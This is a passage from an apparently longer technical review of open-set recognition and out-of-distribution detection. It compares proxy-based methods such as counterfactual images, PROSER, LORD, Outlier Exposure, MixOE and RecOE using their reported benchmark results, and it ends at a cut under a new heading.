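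Searching in the latent space also keeps the result looking like an image. A search over pixels could lower the logits with invisible changes, producing a picture that still shows a husky but is labelled "not a dog".

Neal and colleagues compared their method with MSP, OpenMax and G-OpenMax, which they rebuilt with their own, newer GAN. The rebuilt version interpolates between two encoded images and keeps the results on which the classifier's highest probability is below 0.5, which closes the gap in the original check. The first three datasets had six known classes and four unknown, and Tiny ImageNet had 20 known and 180 unknown. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five random choices of known classes.

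| Method | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no proxies | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| OpenMax, no proxies | 98.1 | 89.4 | 69.5 | 57.6 |
| G-OpenMax, rebuilt | 98.4 | 89.6 | 67.5 | 58.0 |
| Counterfactual images | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 58.6 |

The counterfactual images ranked first on every dataset, but by small margins. On CIFAR-10 they beat OpenMax by 0.4 percentage points, and the standard deviation across the five choices of classes was about four points. The reimplemented G-OpenMax again helped on digits but not on photographs. Closed-set accuracy was at least as good as without proxies, and two points higher on CIFAR-10.

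Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 images in every experiment and don't explain why they chose that number. If they used all the available training images, the generated images make up about 18% of the data on CIFAR-10 (six classes of 5,000 images) and 39% on Tiny ImageNet (20 classes of 500). The share differs only because the datasets differ in size. They didn't vary the number, so their results can't show whether fewer images would have been enough or more would have been better.

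Jang (2021) argues in *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* that all these proxies stay too close to the known classes. A conditional GAN can only produce combinations of known classes, and counterfactual images leave out unknowns that are far from every known class but can still get a confident prediction. Jang instead trains a generator to produce ten different synthetic unknown classes, which the classifier has to tell apart, so the generator can't minimize its loss by producing the same kind of sample for all ten.

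### Mixing two samples

Mixing does without a generator. It takes two samples from different known classes and computes

mixture = t × first sample + (1 − t) × second sample

with t between 0 and 1. This is a convex combination, so the mixture lies on the straight line between the two samples. With pixels, a mixture at t = 0.5 is a double exposure of, say, a husky and a poodle. With features, the calculation uses the numbers inside a network after some of its layers have processed each image, and the result generally corresponds to no picture at all.

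*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) mixes the features of known samples halfway through the network and trains the remaining layers to put the result in a reject class. The method, PROSER, also trains the reject output on ordinary known samples. For an image of a husky, the husky output should be the largest and the reject output the second largest.

When two samples are mixed half-and-half just before the last layer, the mixture's logits are the averages of theirs. Suppose the logits for husky, malamute and poodle are 10, 0 and 0 for a photograph of a husky and 0, 0 and 10 for one of a poodle, with a reject logit of 7 for both. The classifier names both dogs correctly. The mixture has logits of 5, 0 and 5 and a reject logit of 7, so it is rejected. If the reject logit were 2 for both dogs, the mixture would be classified as a husky or a poodle. Keeping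 the reject logit a close second to that of the correct class therefore makes it much easier to reject samples that lie between known classes.

PROSER makes its mixtures from the current batch. It trains the classifier on half of the batch in the usual way, then pairs the other half with a shuffled copy of itself, drops pairs from the same class, and mixes the rest. With a batch of 128 and six known classes, this gives about 53 mixtures alongside 64 ordinary samples, so mixtures make up about 45% of the total. Their loss weight is only 0.1, however, so they have about the same influence as a share of less than 10% would have at full weight.

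Zhou and colleagues chose this weight by experiment, using 15 known and 15 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. They tried weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 for both the mixtures and the loss that puts the reject output second. The best combination was 0.1 for the mixtures and 1 for the other loss, and they used it for all datasets. Such direct tests of the loss weight are rare, but this one used real unknown classes from CIFAR-100, which also supplies the unknowns in two of their benchmarks.

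They also varied the Beta distribution from which t is drawn, keeping its two parameters equal. When both are 1, all values of t are equally likely. Below 1, values near 0 and 1 are more common, and above 1, values near 0.5 are. The table gives the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over the 15 known classes and the unknown class.

| Beta parameter | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
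|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing pixels | 62.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| Mixing features | 63.0 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.7 |

A mixture that is 95% husky is effectively a husky with the wrong label. With the mixing parameter set to 1, a fifth of the mixtures take more than 90% from one parent, compared with about 6% at 2. The score for features was still rising at 2, the highest value tested, so the best setting may be higher.

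Choosing better values of t does little to improve pixel mixtures. Zhou and colleagues point out that a pixel mixture of two classes can land near a third known class, and that further training doesn't move it. A feature mixture changes as the network learns, so training can separate it from the known classes.

PROSER's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 89.1%, compared with 69.9% for counterfactual images. But Zhou and colleagues copied the figures for the older methods from earlier papers, where the classifiers were much weaker. In Neal and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary classifier labelled 80.1% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, with six classes to choose from. The plain network that Zhou and colleagues report reached 92.8%. A better classifier usually gives a better MSP too, so it's hard to say how much of the 19-point difference comes from the mixtures.

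Their comparison on CIFAR-100 is fairer because it starts from the same network. Mixtures and the second-place training each improved on thresholding the plain network's MSP, and using both did best. Accuracy on the known classes fell by at most 0.2 percentage points on the three datasets they checked. The method takes about as long as ordinary training, whereas counterfactual images were the slowest method they timed.

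### Six classifiers and three uses of proxies

None of these experiments compares generated proxies with real ones from the same collection. *LORD* (Koch, Riess and Köhler, 2023) first tests how much real proxies help, then compares mixtures with them.

They use six classifiers: a nearest-neighbour method, a neural network, two versions of the extreme value machine and two kinds of support vector machine. The extreme value machine measures how far each training sample is from the closest samples of other classes and uses these distances to estimate how far the sample's own class extends. A nearby proxy therefore shrinks the region the model assigns to that class.

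Each classifier can use proxies in up to three ways. The first puts all proxies in a single reject class. The second gives each proxy its own class, so that the classifier doesn't have to find one description for unrelated things such as a fox and a teapot. The third, which Koch and colleagues call "known vs. rest", uses proxies only as counterexamples to the known classes. For the neural network, this means training with Dhamija and colleagues' loss to produce uniform outputs on proxies.

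For CIFAR-100, they divide the 20 superclasses into 12 known, 4 proxy and 4 unknown ones, which gives 60, 20 and 20 classes. Since every class has 500 training images, there are 0.33 proxies per known sample, a share of 25%. Whole superclasses go to one group, so a test class never comes from the same superclass as a proxy class. They also use two collections of faces:

| Data | Known classes | Proxy classes | Proxies per known sample | Share ρ |
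|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild | 610 people | 1,070 people | 0.58 | 37% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 6,345 people | 2,115 people | 0.33 | 25% |

All six classifiers use features from a large network pretrained on other data. For CIFAR-100, that data was ImageNet, which covers the supposedly unknown classes. Koch and colleagues argue that the test is still fair, partly because the classifiers themselves never use ImageNet. But the features may make those classes easier to separate than truly new ones would be. All the methods share this advantage, so it matters less for comparisons between them.

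The measure, a point on the OSCR curve, is the percentage of known samples that the classifier accepts and names correctly when it accepts a fixed percentage of unknowns. Koch and colleagues calculate it with new samples of the proxy classes among the test unknowns (the "biased" evaluation) and without them (the "unbiased" evaluation).

The biased gains are large, particularly for the extreme value machine. Training with proxies raised the share of known samples it classified correctly by 17.6 percentage points on CIFAR-100, with 10% of unknowns accepted, and by 20 points on CASIA-WebFace, with 1% accepted. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, the gain was 30.6 points at the very strict setting of 0.05% accepted. The nearest-neighbour method gained up to 21 points on the same faces.

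When the test excludes the proxy classes, the gains shrink and some disappear. The nearest-neighbour method got worse on CIFAR-100 and improved only slightly on faces. The extreme value machine still improved, except on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The neural network with uniform-output training beat its baseline in both evaluations. One of the two support vector machines didn't always benefit.

Both evaluations can be appropriate. The same unregistered staff may pass an airport's face recognition system every day, so photographs of them make ideal proxies. A phone has to reject strangers, so only the unbiased figures apply.

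The face data also show how a reject class can go wrong. Labeled Faces in the Wild has three training photographs of each known person and 1,070 in the reject class. The reject class is therefore more than 350 times as large as any known class, though its overall share is only 37%. The neural network mostly predicted "unknown", and over most of the range it did worse than without proxies. Class weights like those of Palechor and colleagues might have helped. Uniform-output training avoided the problem because it doesn't favor any output for being the most common answer.

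### How many mixtures

Koch and colleagues then replaced the real proxies on CIFAR-100 with mixtures of known features, keeping t between 0.4 and 0.6. They varied the ratio of mixtures to known samples over several orders of magnitude. At a ratio of 0.1, mixtures make up about 9% of the total, and at a ratio of 10, about 91%. The best ratio depended on the classifier.

For the neural network with uniform-output training, AUROC rose steadily up to a ratio of 10. At that ratio, with 10% of unknowns accepted, the network classified 54% of the known samples correctly, compared with 50% without proxies. With 1% accepted, its performance fell until the ratio reached 0.3 and then began to recover. Adding a moderate number of mixtures could therefore worsen results for a user who needs a strict threshold, even though AUROC rises. With a reject class, the neural network didn't benefit from mixtures.

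The extreme value machine improved with all three uses of proxies, and mixtures helped it at least as much as the 20 real proxy classes. With 1% of unknowns accepted, the percentage of known samples it classified correctly kept rising through the highest ratio tested. But with a reject class, performance at 10% of unknowns accepted dropped sharply at high ratios, because the mixtures took over space that belonged to known classes. Koch and colleagues recommend "known vs. rest" for this classifier because its results were more stable.

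One support vector machine did best at a ratio of only 0.1, where its AUROC was about 1.2 points above its baseline, and did worse at higher ratios. The other support vector machine and the nearest-neighbour method got worse with mixtures.

Mixtures can, surprisingly, match real proxies, even though the real proxies come from the same collection as the test classes. This is possibly because the real proxies belong to four superclasses and cover only a few regions, whereas 60 known classes can form 1,770 pairs. The mixtures also lie between the known classes, where an unknown is most likely to cause confusion. They can't represent anything outside that space, and neither the CIFAR-100 experiments nor those of Zhou and colleagues on the same collection test very distant unknowns.

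Koch and colleagues suggest trying mixtures first, since they take almost no effort to make, and collecting real proxies if the classifier benefits.

### Mixtures that land inside a known class

If malamutes lie between huskies and some third breed in feature space, a mixture of huskies and that breed can fall among the malamutes. The classifier is then trained to treat a point that looks like a malamute as unknown. Koch and colleagues call this the occupation problem. It's less serious in PROSER than with fixed features, because PROSER keeps changing the features during training and can move the malamutes away from the mixtures.

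Misplaced mixtures harm the nearest-neighbour method most. It compares an input's distance to the closest training sample with its distance to the closest sample of a different class, and rejects the input when the two are similar. One such mixture next to a malamute is enough to make the classifier reject the malamute.

Koch and colleagues keep a mixture only if it is further than α × d from the centre of every known class, where d is the average distance between those centres. They tried α values of 0 (no filtering), 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

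Besides stray mixtures, the filter removes those too close to the centres of their own two parent classes. If both parents lay exactly at their class centres, an equal mixture would be halfway between them. At α = 0.6, it would survive only if the centres were more than 1.2 times the average distance apart, and at α = 1 only if they were more than twice the average distance apart. Real samples scatter around their centres, so more mixtures survive than this calculation suggests. Still, a high α favours mixtures of dissimilar classes and discards those between similar breeds, where a near unknown would probably fall.

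The results reflect this trade-off. At α = 0.8 or more, the nearest-neighbour method gained accuracy instead of losing it, with an AUROC up to 3.4 points above its baseline, but its performance remained erratic when it accepted 1% of unknowns. The neural network hardly benefited from the filter. At α = 1, its AUROC fell once there was more than one mixture per known sample, and Koch and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed variety the network needed. The extreme value machine did better with weak or no filtering when its threshold was set to accept 1% of unknowns, and with α = 0.8 when it was set to accept 10%.

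## Outlier Exposure: real images and text collected from elsewhere

Outlier Exposure takes its proxies from a large, varied collection of real images or text rather than building them from the known classes. The hope is that a network trained to make low-confidence predictions on thousands of different things will also do so on something new. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, researchers generally assumed that good proxies had to be synthetic or carefully chosen to lie close to the known data.

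### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier, which took 100 epochs (passes over the known data) for the CIFAR datasets. They then fine-tuned a copy for ten more epochs at a much lower learning rate, adding the uniform-output loss on proxies from 80 Million Tiny Images. Each fine-tuning epoch ends when the known data runs out, so fine-tuning uses only part of the proxy pool. In many of the experiments, this was about 1%, or roughly 800,000 images. Ten epochs of CIFAR contain 500,000 known samples, so proxies would make up around 60% of the fine-tuning samples.

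Outlier Exposure sets λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, to keep accuracy on the known classes nearly unchanged. The procedure averages the two losses separately, so a λ of 0.5 gives the proxies one third of the total weight, however many each batch contains.

The table gives the results for images, averaged over eight or nine sets of test unknowns. FPR95 here is the percentage of known samples wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unknowns.

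| Known classes | Proxies | FPR95 without proxies | FPR95 with OE | AUROC without proxies | AUROC with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet, about 22,000 classes | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
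| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet, about 22,000 classes | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The text classifiers improved as much. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unknowns, training with Wikipedia sentences as proxies cut the false alarm rate from 42.4% to 4.9% for newsgroup posts, from 43.5% to 0.8% for questions, and from 74.9% to 27.3% for film reviews.

These averages somewhat overstate the method's practical benefit, because they include artificial noise and computer-generated blobs, which few users need to detect. On the five test sets of real images, FPR95 fell from 40.3% to 14.9% with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and from 70.0% to 53.3% with CIFAR-100. Both improvements are large, but the CIFAR-100 classifier still rejects more than half of its known samples when set to catch 95% of the real unknowns.

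Proxies helped least when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. When the known classes were CIFAR-100 and the unknowns CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene tested on 69 new kinds, FPR95 did not improve (87.3% without proxies, 87.5% with them). Tiny ImageNet was an exception, with FPR95 falling from 67.3% to 11.6% when the unknowns were the 800 other classes of the standard ImageNet set. Its proxies came from the wider ImageNet collection, so they probably included close relatives of many test classes.

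Fine-tuning barely reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate on known classes rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with proxies from the beginning did better, with an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%. Hendrycks and colleagues used fine-tuning in their main experiments because it needs less time and sometimes less memory.

They also found that, for networks trained this way, the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output is a better score than MSP. MSP uses only the largest probability, whereas the cross-entropy depends on the probabilities of all classes and rises when the network gives some of them probabilities near zero. Switching to it lowered FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet and from 28.2% to 19.6% on Places365, with no further training.

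Outlier Exposure also works for detectors that aren't classifiers. A density estimator trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher probability than CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that penalises the network unless it assigns proxies a lower probability than known images by a set margin. The AUROC on house numbers rose to 75.8%.

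### What makes a proxy useful

Proxies that Hendrycks and colleagues made by adding noise to known images didn't work. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

GAN images did slightly better. The comparison used Lee and colleagues' joint training of a classifier and a GAN, but with the default settings and a single network for all test sets. The last row of the table shows results after the GAN-trained network was fine-tuned on real stand-in images with Outlier Exposure.

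| Training | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies | 32.3 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| GAN images | 37.3 | 89.6 | 66.2 | 69.3 |
| GAN images, then real images | 11.8 | 97.2 | 49.0 | 77.9 |

Without tuning on the test unknowns, the GAN loses most of its benefit, and on CIFAR-10 its FPR95 is worse than with no proxies. The last row shows the effect of adding real images to GAN images, not the effect of real images alone. But the main experiments, which used no GAN, gave a similar AUROC on CIFAR-10 (97.8%), so the real images probably account for nearly all of the gain. The comparison also uses a 2017 GAN, so it is weak evidence of what newer generators could do.

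The variety of proxies matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as proxies and measured AUPR, which would be about 17% for random guessing at their ratio of one unknown to five known samples. Ten classes gave 78.5%, 30 gave 85.1% and 50 gave 85.3%, and adding the rest barely helped. In the main experiments, AUPR was 59.2% without proxies and 90.5% with the large pool. If the test sets were the same, ten proxy classes gave about three fifths of that gain.

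This experiment can't separate variety from number. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so going from ten classes to 30 also raises the number of proxies from 5,000 to 15,000. Two other results suggest that variety matters even when the number is fixed at 50,000. Using only 50,000 images from the large pool made detection negligibly worse, so number matters little beyond that point. But when the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, which cover only ten classes, served as proxies for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved on the baseline.

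The proxies apparently don't have to resemble the unknowns. The house-number classifier's proxies were photographs of natural scenes and objects, yet its FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on emojis and icons, and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. But house numbers may be an easy case, because they occupy such a small part of the space of images that almost any varied collection surrounds them. Lee and colleagues also found real proxies very effective for house numbers. A classifier of a hundred kinds of object has many more gaps between its known classes.

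For text, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues made the Wikipedia sentences look more like the known text. For a character-level language model, for example, they converted the proxies to lower case and dropped characters that never occur in the known text. Otherwise a network could separate every proxy by its capital letters and satisfy the loss perfectly without learning anything about the content. Once they had removed such cues, the source made little difference. For the film reviews, replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%.

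Closer proxies aren't always better, though. In another experiment, giving more weight to the proxies that were hardest for the network made the hardest test unknowns easier to detect, but made detection of noise slightly worse.

The Outlier Exposure paper also reports that a reject class was less competitive than uniform outputs, but gives no figures. The difference may be partly due to how outliers were scored. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' later comparison, a reject class did about as well as uniform-output training when the score combined the reject output with the classifier's confidence.

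### Larger benchmarks

Use of the original image pool has been discontinued because it contains biased and offensive images, according to *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024). That paper instead uses a cleaned subset of 300,000 images that Hendrycks and colleagues prepared. The smaller size shouldn't matter much, since 50,000 images were nearly enough in the original experiments.

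A more serious problem is overlap between the proxies and the test unknowns. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that their previous version had this overlap, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. In the new version, no class is in both sets. For CIFAR, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that aren't in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597 proxy classes. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, the proxies are the other 800 classes of the standard set.

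The table compares AUROC under MSP with and without Outlier Exposure.

| Known classes | Training | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No proxies | 88.0 | 90.7 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | OE | 94.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | No proxies | 80.3 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | OE | 88.3 | 81.4 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | No proxies | 83.3 | 90.1 | 86.4 |
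| ImageNet, 200 classes | OE | 84.8 | 89.0 | 85.8 |

On CIFAR-100, near unknowns gained more than far ones, the reverse of the pattern in the original experiments. The two near test sets are CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the close resemblance between Tiny ImageNet and the proxies. The average of 88.3% across the two sets could come from near-perfect detection of Tiny ImageNet and about 77% on CIFAR-10, which would be hardly any improvement on CIFAR-10. The classes in Tiny ImageNet are new, but its images come from the same source as the proxies and a different source than the known samples. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to tell ImageNet images from CIFAR images.

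The 200-class ImageNet test removes this shortcut, since known samples and proxies come from the same collection. The gain on near unknowns shrinks to 1.5 percentage points, and detection of far unknowns gets 1.1 points worse. ASH, a method that only adjusts a trained network's activations and needs no proxies, reaches 93.9% on the same far unknowns. The two settings also differ in other ways, such as image size, so the shortcut may not explain the whole difference.

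Zhang and colleagues didn't test Outlier Exposure with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known. They found it hard to assemble stand-in samples that don't overlap with the test unknowns, and no method of this kind had yet succeeded at that scale.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran this test in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* and confirmed the earlier success on small images. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the 300,000-image subset as proxies, average AUROC under MSP rose from 93.4% to 98.6% over six test sets, while closed-set accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.2%. Some of these test sets are too easy, however. Zhang and colleagues exclude one of them, a resized version of the LSUN scenes, because its images contain obvious artefacts that make them easy to detect. When 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet were known and the other 180 unknown, Outlier Exposure lowered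 AUROC slightly, from 79.8% to 78.7%.

For the larger test, Wang, Vaze and Han used a benchmark whose unknown classes are of the same general kind as the known ones. A bird classifier, for example, has to reject other species of bird. They tried taking proxies from Places, a set of scene photographs, and from YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million photographs from the web. Each figure below is an AUROC averaged over an easy and a hard set of unknown classes.

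| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proxies | 77.7 | 83.8 | 88.1 | 86.6 |
| OE with Places | 79.0 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 83.8 |
| OE with YFCC15M | 76.0 | 72.7 | 77.7 | 70.4 |

Only one of the eight combinations improved on training without proxies, and the largest source of proxies reduced performance the most. Using the highest logit as the score may put Outlier Exposure at some disadvantage, because training for uniform outputs makes the logits equal but doesn't stop them all from being high. On CIFAR-10, though, the highest logit and MSP gave almost the same AUROC after Outlier Exposure.

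Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the failure to the distance between proxies and unknowns. In the small-scale tests, they found that the training images nearest to the unknown images in the network's feature space were proxies. In the ImageNet tests, the nearest images were not consistently proxies, so training on proxies had often taught the network nothing specific about that kind of image. They then measured the distance between each test set and each set of proxies in two ways, by the average distance from an unknown to its nearest proxies and by a statistical comparison of the two whole sets. Detection got worse as either distance grew.

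One would expect this relationship from the Wasserstein bound behind DAL, in which a gap between proxies and unknowns remains however many proxies there are. The correlation covers a modest number of datasets, but another of their results supports it. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing the 300,000 random images with YFCC15M, which has about fifty times as many, didn't improve detection.

It also limits the finding that proxies needn't resemble the unknowns. A broad collection can cover the space around ten digits or ten kinds of object fairly densely, but nobody has one that does this for a thousand classes. A bird classifier trained with scene photographs as proxies mostly learns to recognise pictures without a prominent bird.

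### Mixing proxies into the known classes

*Mixture Outlier Exposure* (2021) addresses this last problem, where all the known classes are types of the same thing. A random photograph is a poor stand-in for an unknown class that differs from a known one only in the shape of a wing. In one of the paper's tests, 150 of 200 classes are known and the other 50 are unknown.

MixOE blends known images with proxies pixel by pixel and blends the training targets in the same proportion. For the dog classifier with 116 breeds, a mixture of 70% husky and 30% kitchen would have a target of slightly over 70% for husky, with the rest spread evenly over the other breeds. The network's confidence should then fall gradually as an image moves away from a known class. The loss in plain Outlier Exposure specifies the output for huskies and for kitchens, but not for mixtures of the two. PROSER also creates mixtures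 near the known classes, but it blends pairs of known samples and always assigns the result to the reject class.

A picture of a husky blended with one of a kitchen still doesn't look much like a wolf, so the mixtures may not resemble the near unknowns. On general benchmarks, MixOE has no clear advantage. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 81.0% for near unknowns, barely above the 80.3% without proxies and well below plain Outlier Exposure's 88.3%. Accuracy was also lower, at 75.1%. But these benchmarks contain quite different kinds of object, so they don't test MixOE on the problem it was designed for.

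### RecOE: comparing two subspaces

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a classifier's outputs discard much of the information in its internal features. Their method, RecOE, learns one description of the features of known samples and another for those of collected proxies, then checks which description fits a new input better.

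Each description is a subspace, a limited set of directions in feature space. Suppose each image has only two features, with known samples varying along the horizontal axis and proxies along the vertical one. An image with features (0.8, 0.6) can be approximated by the nearest point on the horizontal axis, (0.8, 0). The squared distance to that point, 0.36, is the image's reconstruction error in the known subspace. Its error in the proxy subspace is 0.64. The detection score is the proxy error minus the known error, here 0.28, and a high score means the image looks known. An image at (0.6, 0.8) would score −0.28.

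In the ImageNet experiments, an image has 2,048 features and each subspace has 512 directions. RecOE scales every feature vector to length one and subtracts the average for the relevant group before measuring the errors. It then trains the network and both subspaces together, using the ordinary classification loss on known samples plus three other terms:

- A fitting term lowers the error of known samples in the known subspace and of proxies in the proxy subspace.
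- A separation term penalises a sample whose error in the *other* group's subspace is below a set margin.
- A small overlap term discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions.

The separation term matters most. On CIFAR-10, the full method accepted 4.4% of unknowns at the threshold that accepts 95% of known samples. Removing the separation term raised this to 29.2%, while removing the fitting term raised it to 14.9% and removing the overlap term raised it only to 4.8%. Plain Outlier Exposure accepted 13.8%.

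Shen and colleagues ran two tests on ImageNet. In the main one, all 1,000 standard classes are known, and the proxies come from ImageNet-21K-P, a much larger set of ImageNet classes. In the other, 100 of the standard classes are known and 800 others are proxies. Both tests use the same four datasets as unknowns. FPR95 is again the percentage of unknowns accepted, unlike in the original Outlier Exposure experiments.

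| Known classes and proxies | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Closed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 known, ImageNet-21K-P | OE | 61.94 | 81.58 | 75.90 |
| 1,000 known, ImageNet-21K-P | RecOE | 36.32 | 91.06 | 75.69 |
| 100 known, 800 proxy classes | OE | 69.17 | 85.78 | 77.26 |
| 100 known, 800 proxy classes | RecOE | 63.57 | 80.78 | 78.90 |

RecOE is far ahead in the main test. Plain Outlier Exposure does worse than even Mahalanobis++, a distance-based method that uses no proxies and has an FPR95 of 49.5%. MixOE does worse than plain Outlier Exposure, at 70.1%. However, Shen and colleagues don't mention removing ImageNet-21K-P classes that also occur in the test sets, so the overlap that kept Zhang and colleagues from running this experiment could affect the results. RecOE and plain Outlier Exposure used the same proxies, so the overlap alone wouldn't explain RecOE's lead unless a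 method that models the proxies in detail gains more from it.

RecOE accepted only 7.9% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 50.2%. On Textures, a set of close-up surface patterns, RecOE accepted 55.1% of the images and Mahalanobis++ only 5.7%. RecOE's score compares an image's errors in the two subspaces, so if the image fits both badly, the two large errors nearly cancel out. A woven surface, for example, may resemble neither the known objects nor the proxies. Mahalanobis++ measures only how far an input is from the known data, so it catches such images easily.

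The test with 800 proxy classes is cleaner because the known samples and proxies come from the same collection, and the four test sets are standard unknowns for all 1,000 classes, so they shouldn't contain the proxy classes. In this test, RecOE has a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC, each by five to six percentage points.

That is possible because FPR95 describes a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them. Subtracting AUROC from 100% gives the percentage of unknowns accepted, averaged over all acceptance rates for known samples from 0 to 100%. This average is 14.2% for Outlier Exposure and 19.2% for RecOE. When 95% of known samples are accepted, however, RecOE accepts fewer unknowns, so the two ROC curves must cross. Thresholds more lenient than that one can account for at most 1.5 points of the five-point gap in AUROC. The rest must come from stricter thresholds, where Outlier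 Exposure accepts fewer unknowns on average.

The better method therefore depends on how many known inputs a user can tolerate rejecting. RecOE is better for someone who must accept 95% of them, though it would still accept 64 of every 100 unknowns, against 69 for Outlier Exposure. Someone who can send a fifth or a third of the known inputs to a human for checking may do better with Outlier Exposure. The published averages don't show the rejection rate at which Outlier Exposure becomes the better choice.

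RecOE's lower AUROC means that it rates more of the unknowns as more likely to be known than typical known samples. One possible reason is that its score depends only on whether an input resembles the known samples more than the proxies, and not on the classifier's confidence. A reject output used alone works in much the same way, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found it unreliable for near unknowns. MSP also falls when an image looks generally familiar but fits no single class. Combining RecOE's score with MSP would test this explanation, but Shen and colleagues don't report doing this.

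They take the result as evidence that RecOE doesn't depend solely on a varied set of proxies like ImageNet-21K-P. The accuracy and FPR95 results support this, but RecOE's lead in FPR95 falls from 25.6 points to 5.6, and its 9.5-point lead in AUROC becomes a 5-point deficit. The number of known classes also changed, so the proxies may not be the only cause. They don't report how much the results varied between runs in the smaller test. In the main test, RecOE's FPR95 had a standard deviation of two points over three runs.

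## How many outliers are needed, and how clean they must be

Outlier Exposure uses pools of hundreds of thousands or millions of images, although Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 did nearly as well. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) reduced the number to as few as one and found that a few dozen can be useful.

### A single known class

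They worked on anomaly detection, where only one class, called the normal class, is known. They took a labelled collection such as CIFAR-10, declared one class normal (automobiles, say) and treated the other nine as unknowns. They then trained the network on automobiles and on random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, with all CIFAR images removed. Each class took a turn as the normal one, and they averaged the AUROC over all of them. For ImageNet, they did the same with 30 classes, using outliers from the part of the larger ImageNet collection outside the standard thousand classes.

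They compared two ways of using the outliers. A binary classifier treats normal images and outliers as two ordinary classes and separates them with a flat boundary in feature space. Everything on the normal side counts as normal, however far it is from any automobile. A hypersphere classifier instead gives an image with features φ(x) a probability of being normal of

exp(−‖φ(x)‖²)

An image at the origin gets a probability of 1, and one at a distance of 2 gets about 0.02. Training therefore pulls normal images towards the origin and pushes outliers away, so the accepted region stays small. This probably matters most when there are few outliers, because they can't surround the normal class.

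Ruff and colleagues repeatedly doubled the number of outliers, from one to the most that training could use without repeats. With 64 outliers, the binary classifier beat the best earlier result on ImageNet, an AUROC of 85.7%. With 128, it was competitive on CIFAR-10 with methods that use no outliers. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues repeated the comparison against CSI, a stronger method that uses no outliers, and needed about 256 outliers to beat it on ImageNet. The hypersphere classifier was ahead only with fewer than 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and about 32 on ImageNet.

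The table gives their AUROC with the full pools. Deep SVDD is the hypersphere method trained on normal images alone.

| Collection | Deep SVDD, no outliers | CSI, no outliers | Hypersphere, full pool | Binary, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 61.1 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Birds, 200 species | 59.0 | – | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Textures, 47 kinds | 56.8 | – | 72.7 | 73.3 |
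| Handwritten digits | 97.6 | – | 98.2 | 98.4 |

Every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet batch had 128 normal images and 128 outliers. When fewer than 128 outliers were available, training reused them with random crops, flips and colour changes. With a single outlier, half of every batch consisted of altered copies of one picture. Outliers therefore always made up half of each batch, and only the number and variety of the original outlier images changed.

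These experiments say almost nothing about closed-set accuracy, because a classifier with one known class has no other class to confuse it with.

### The best and worst single outlier

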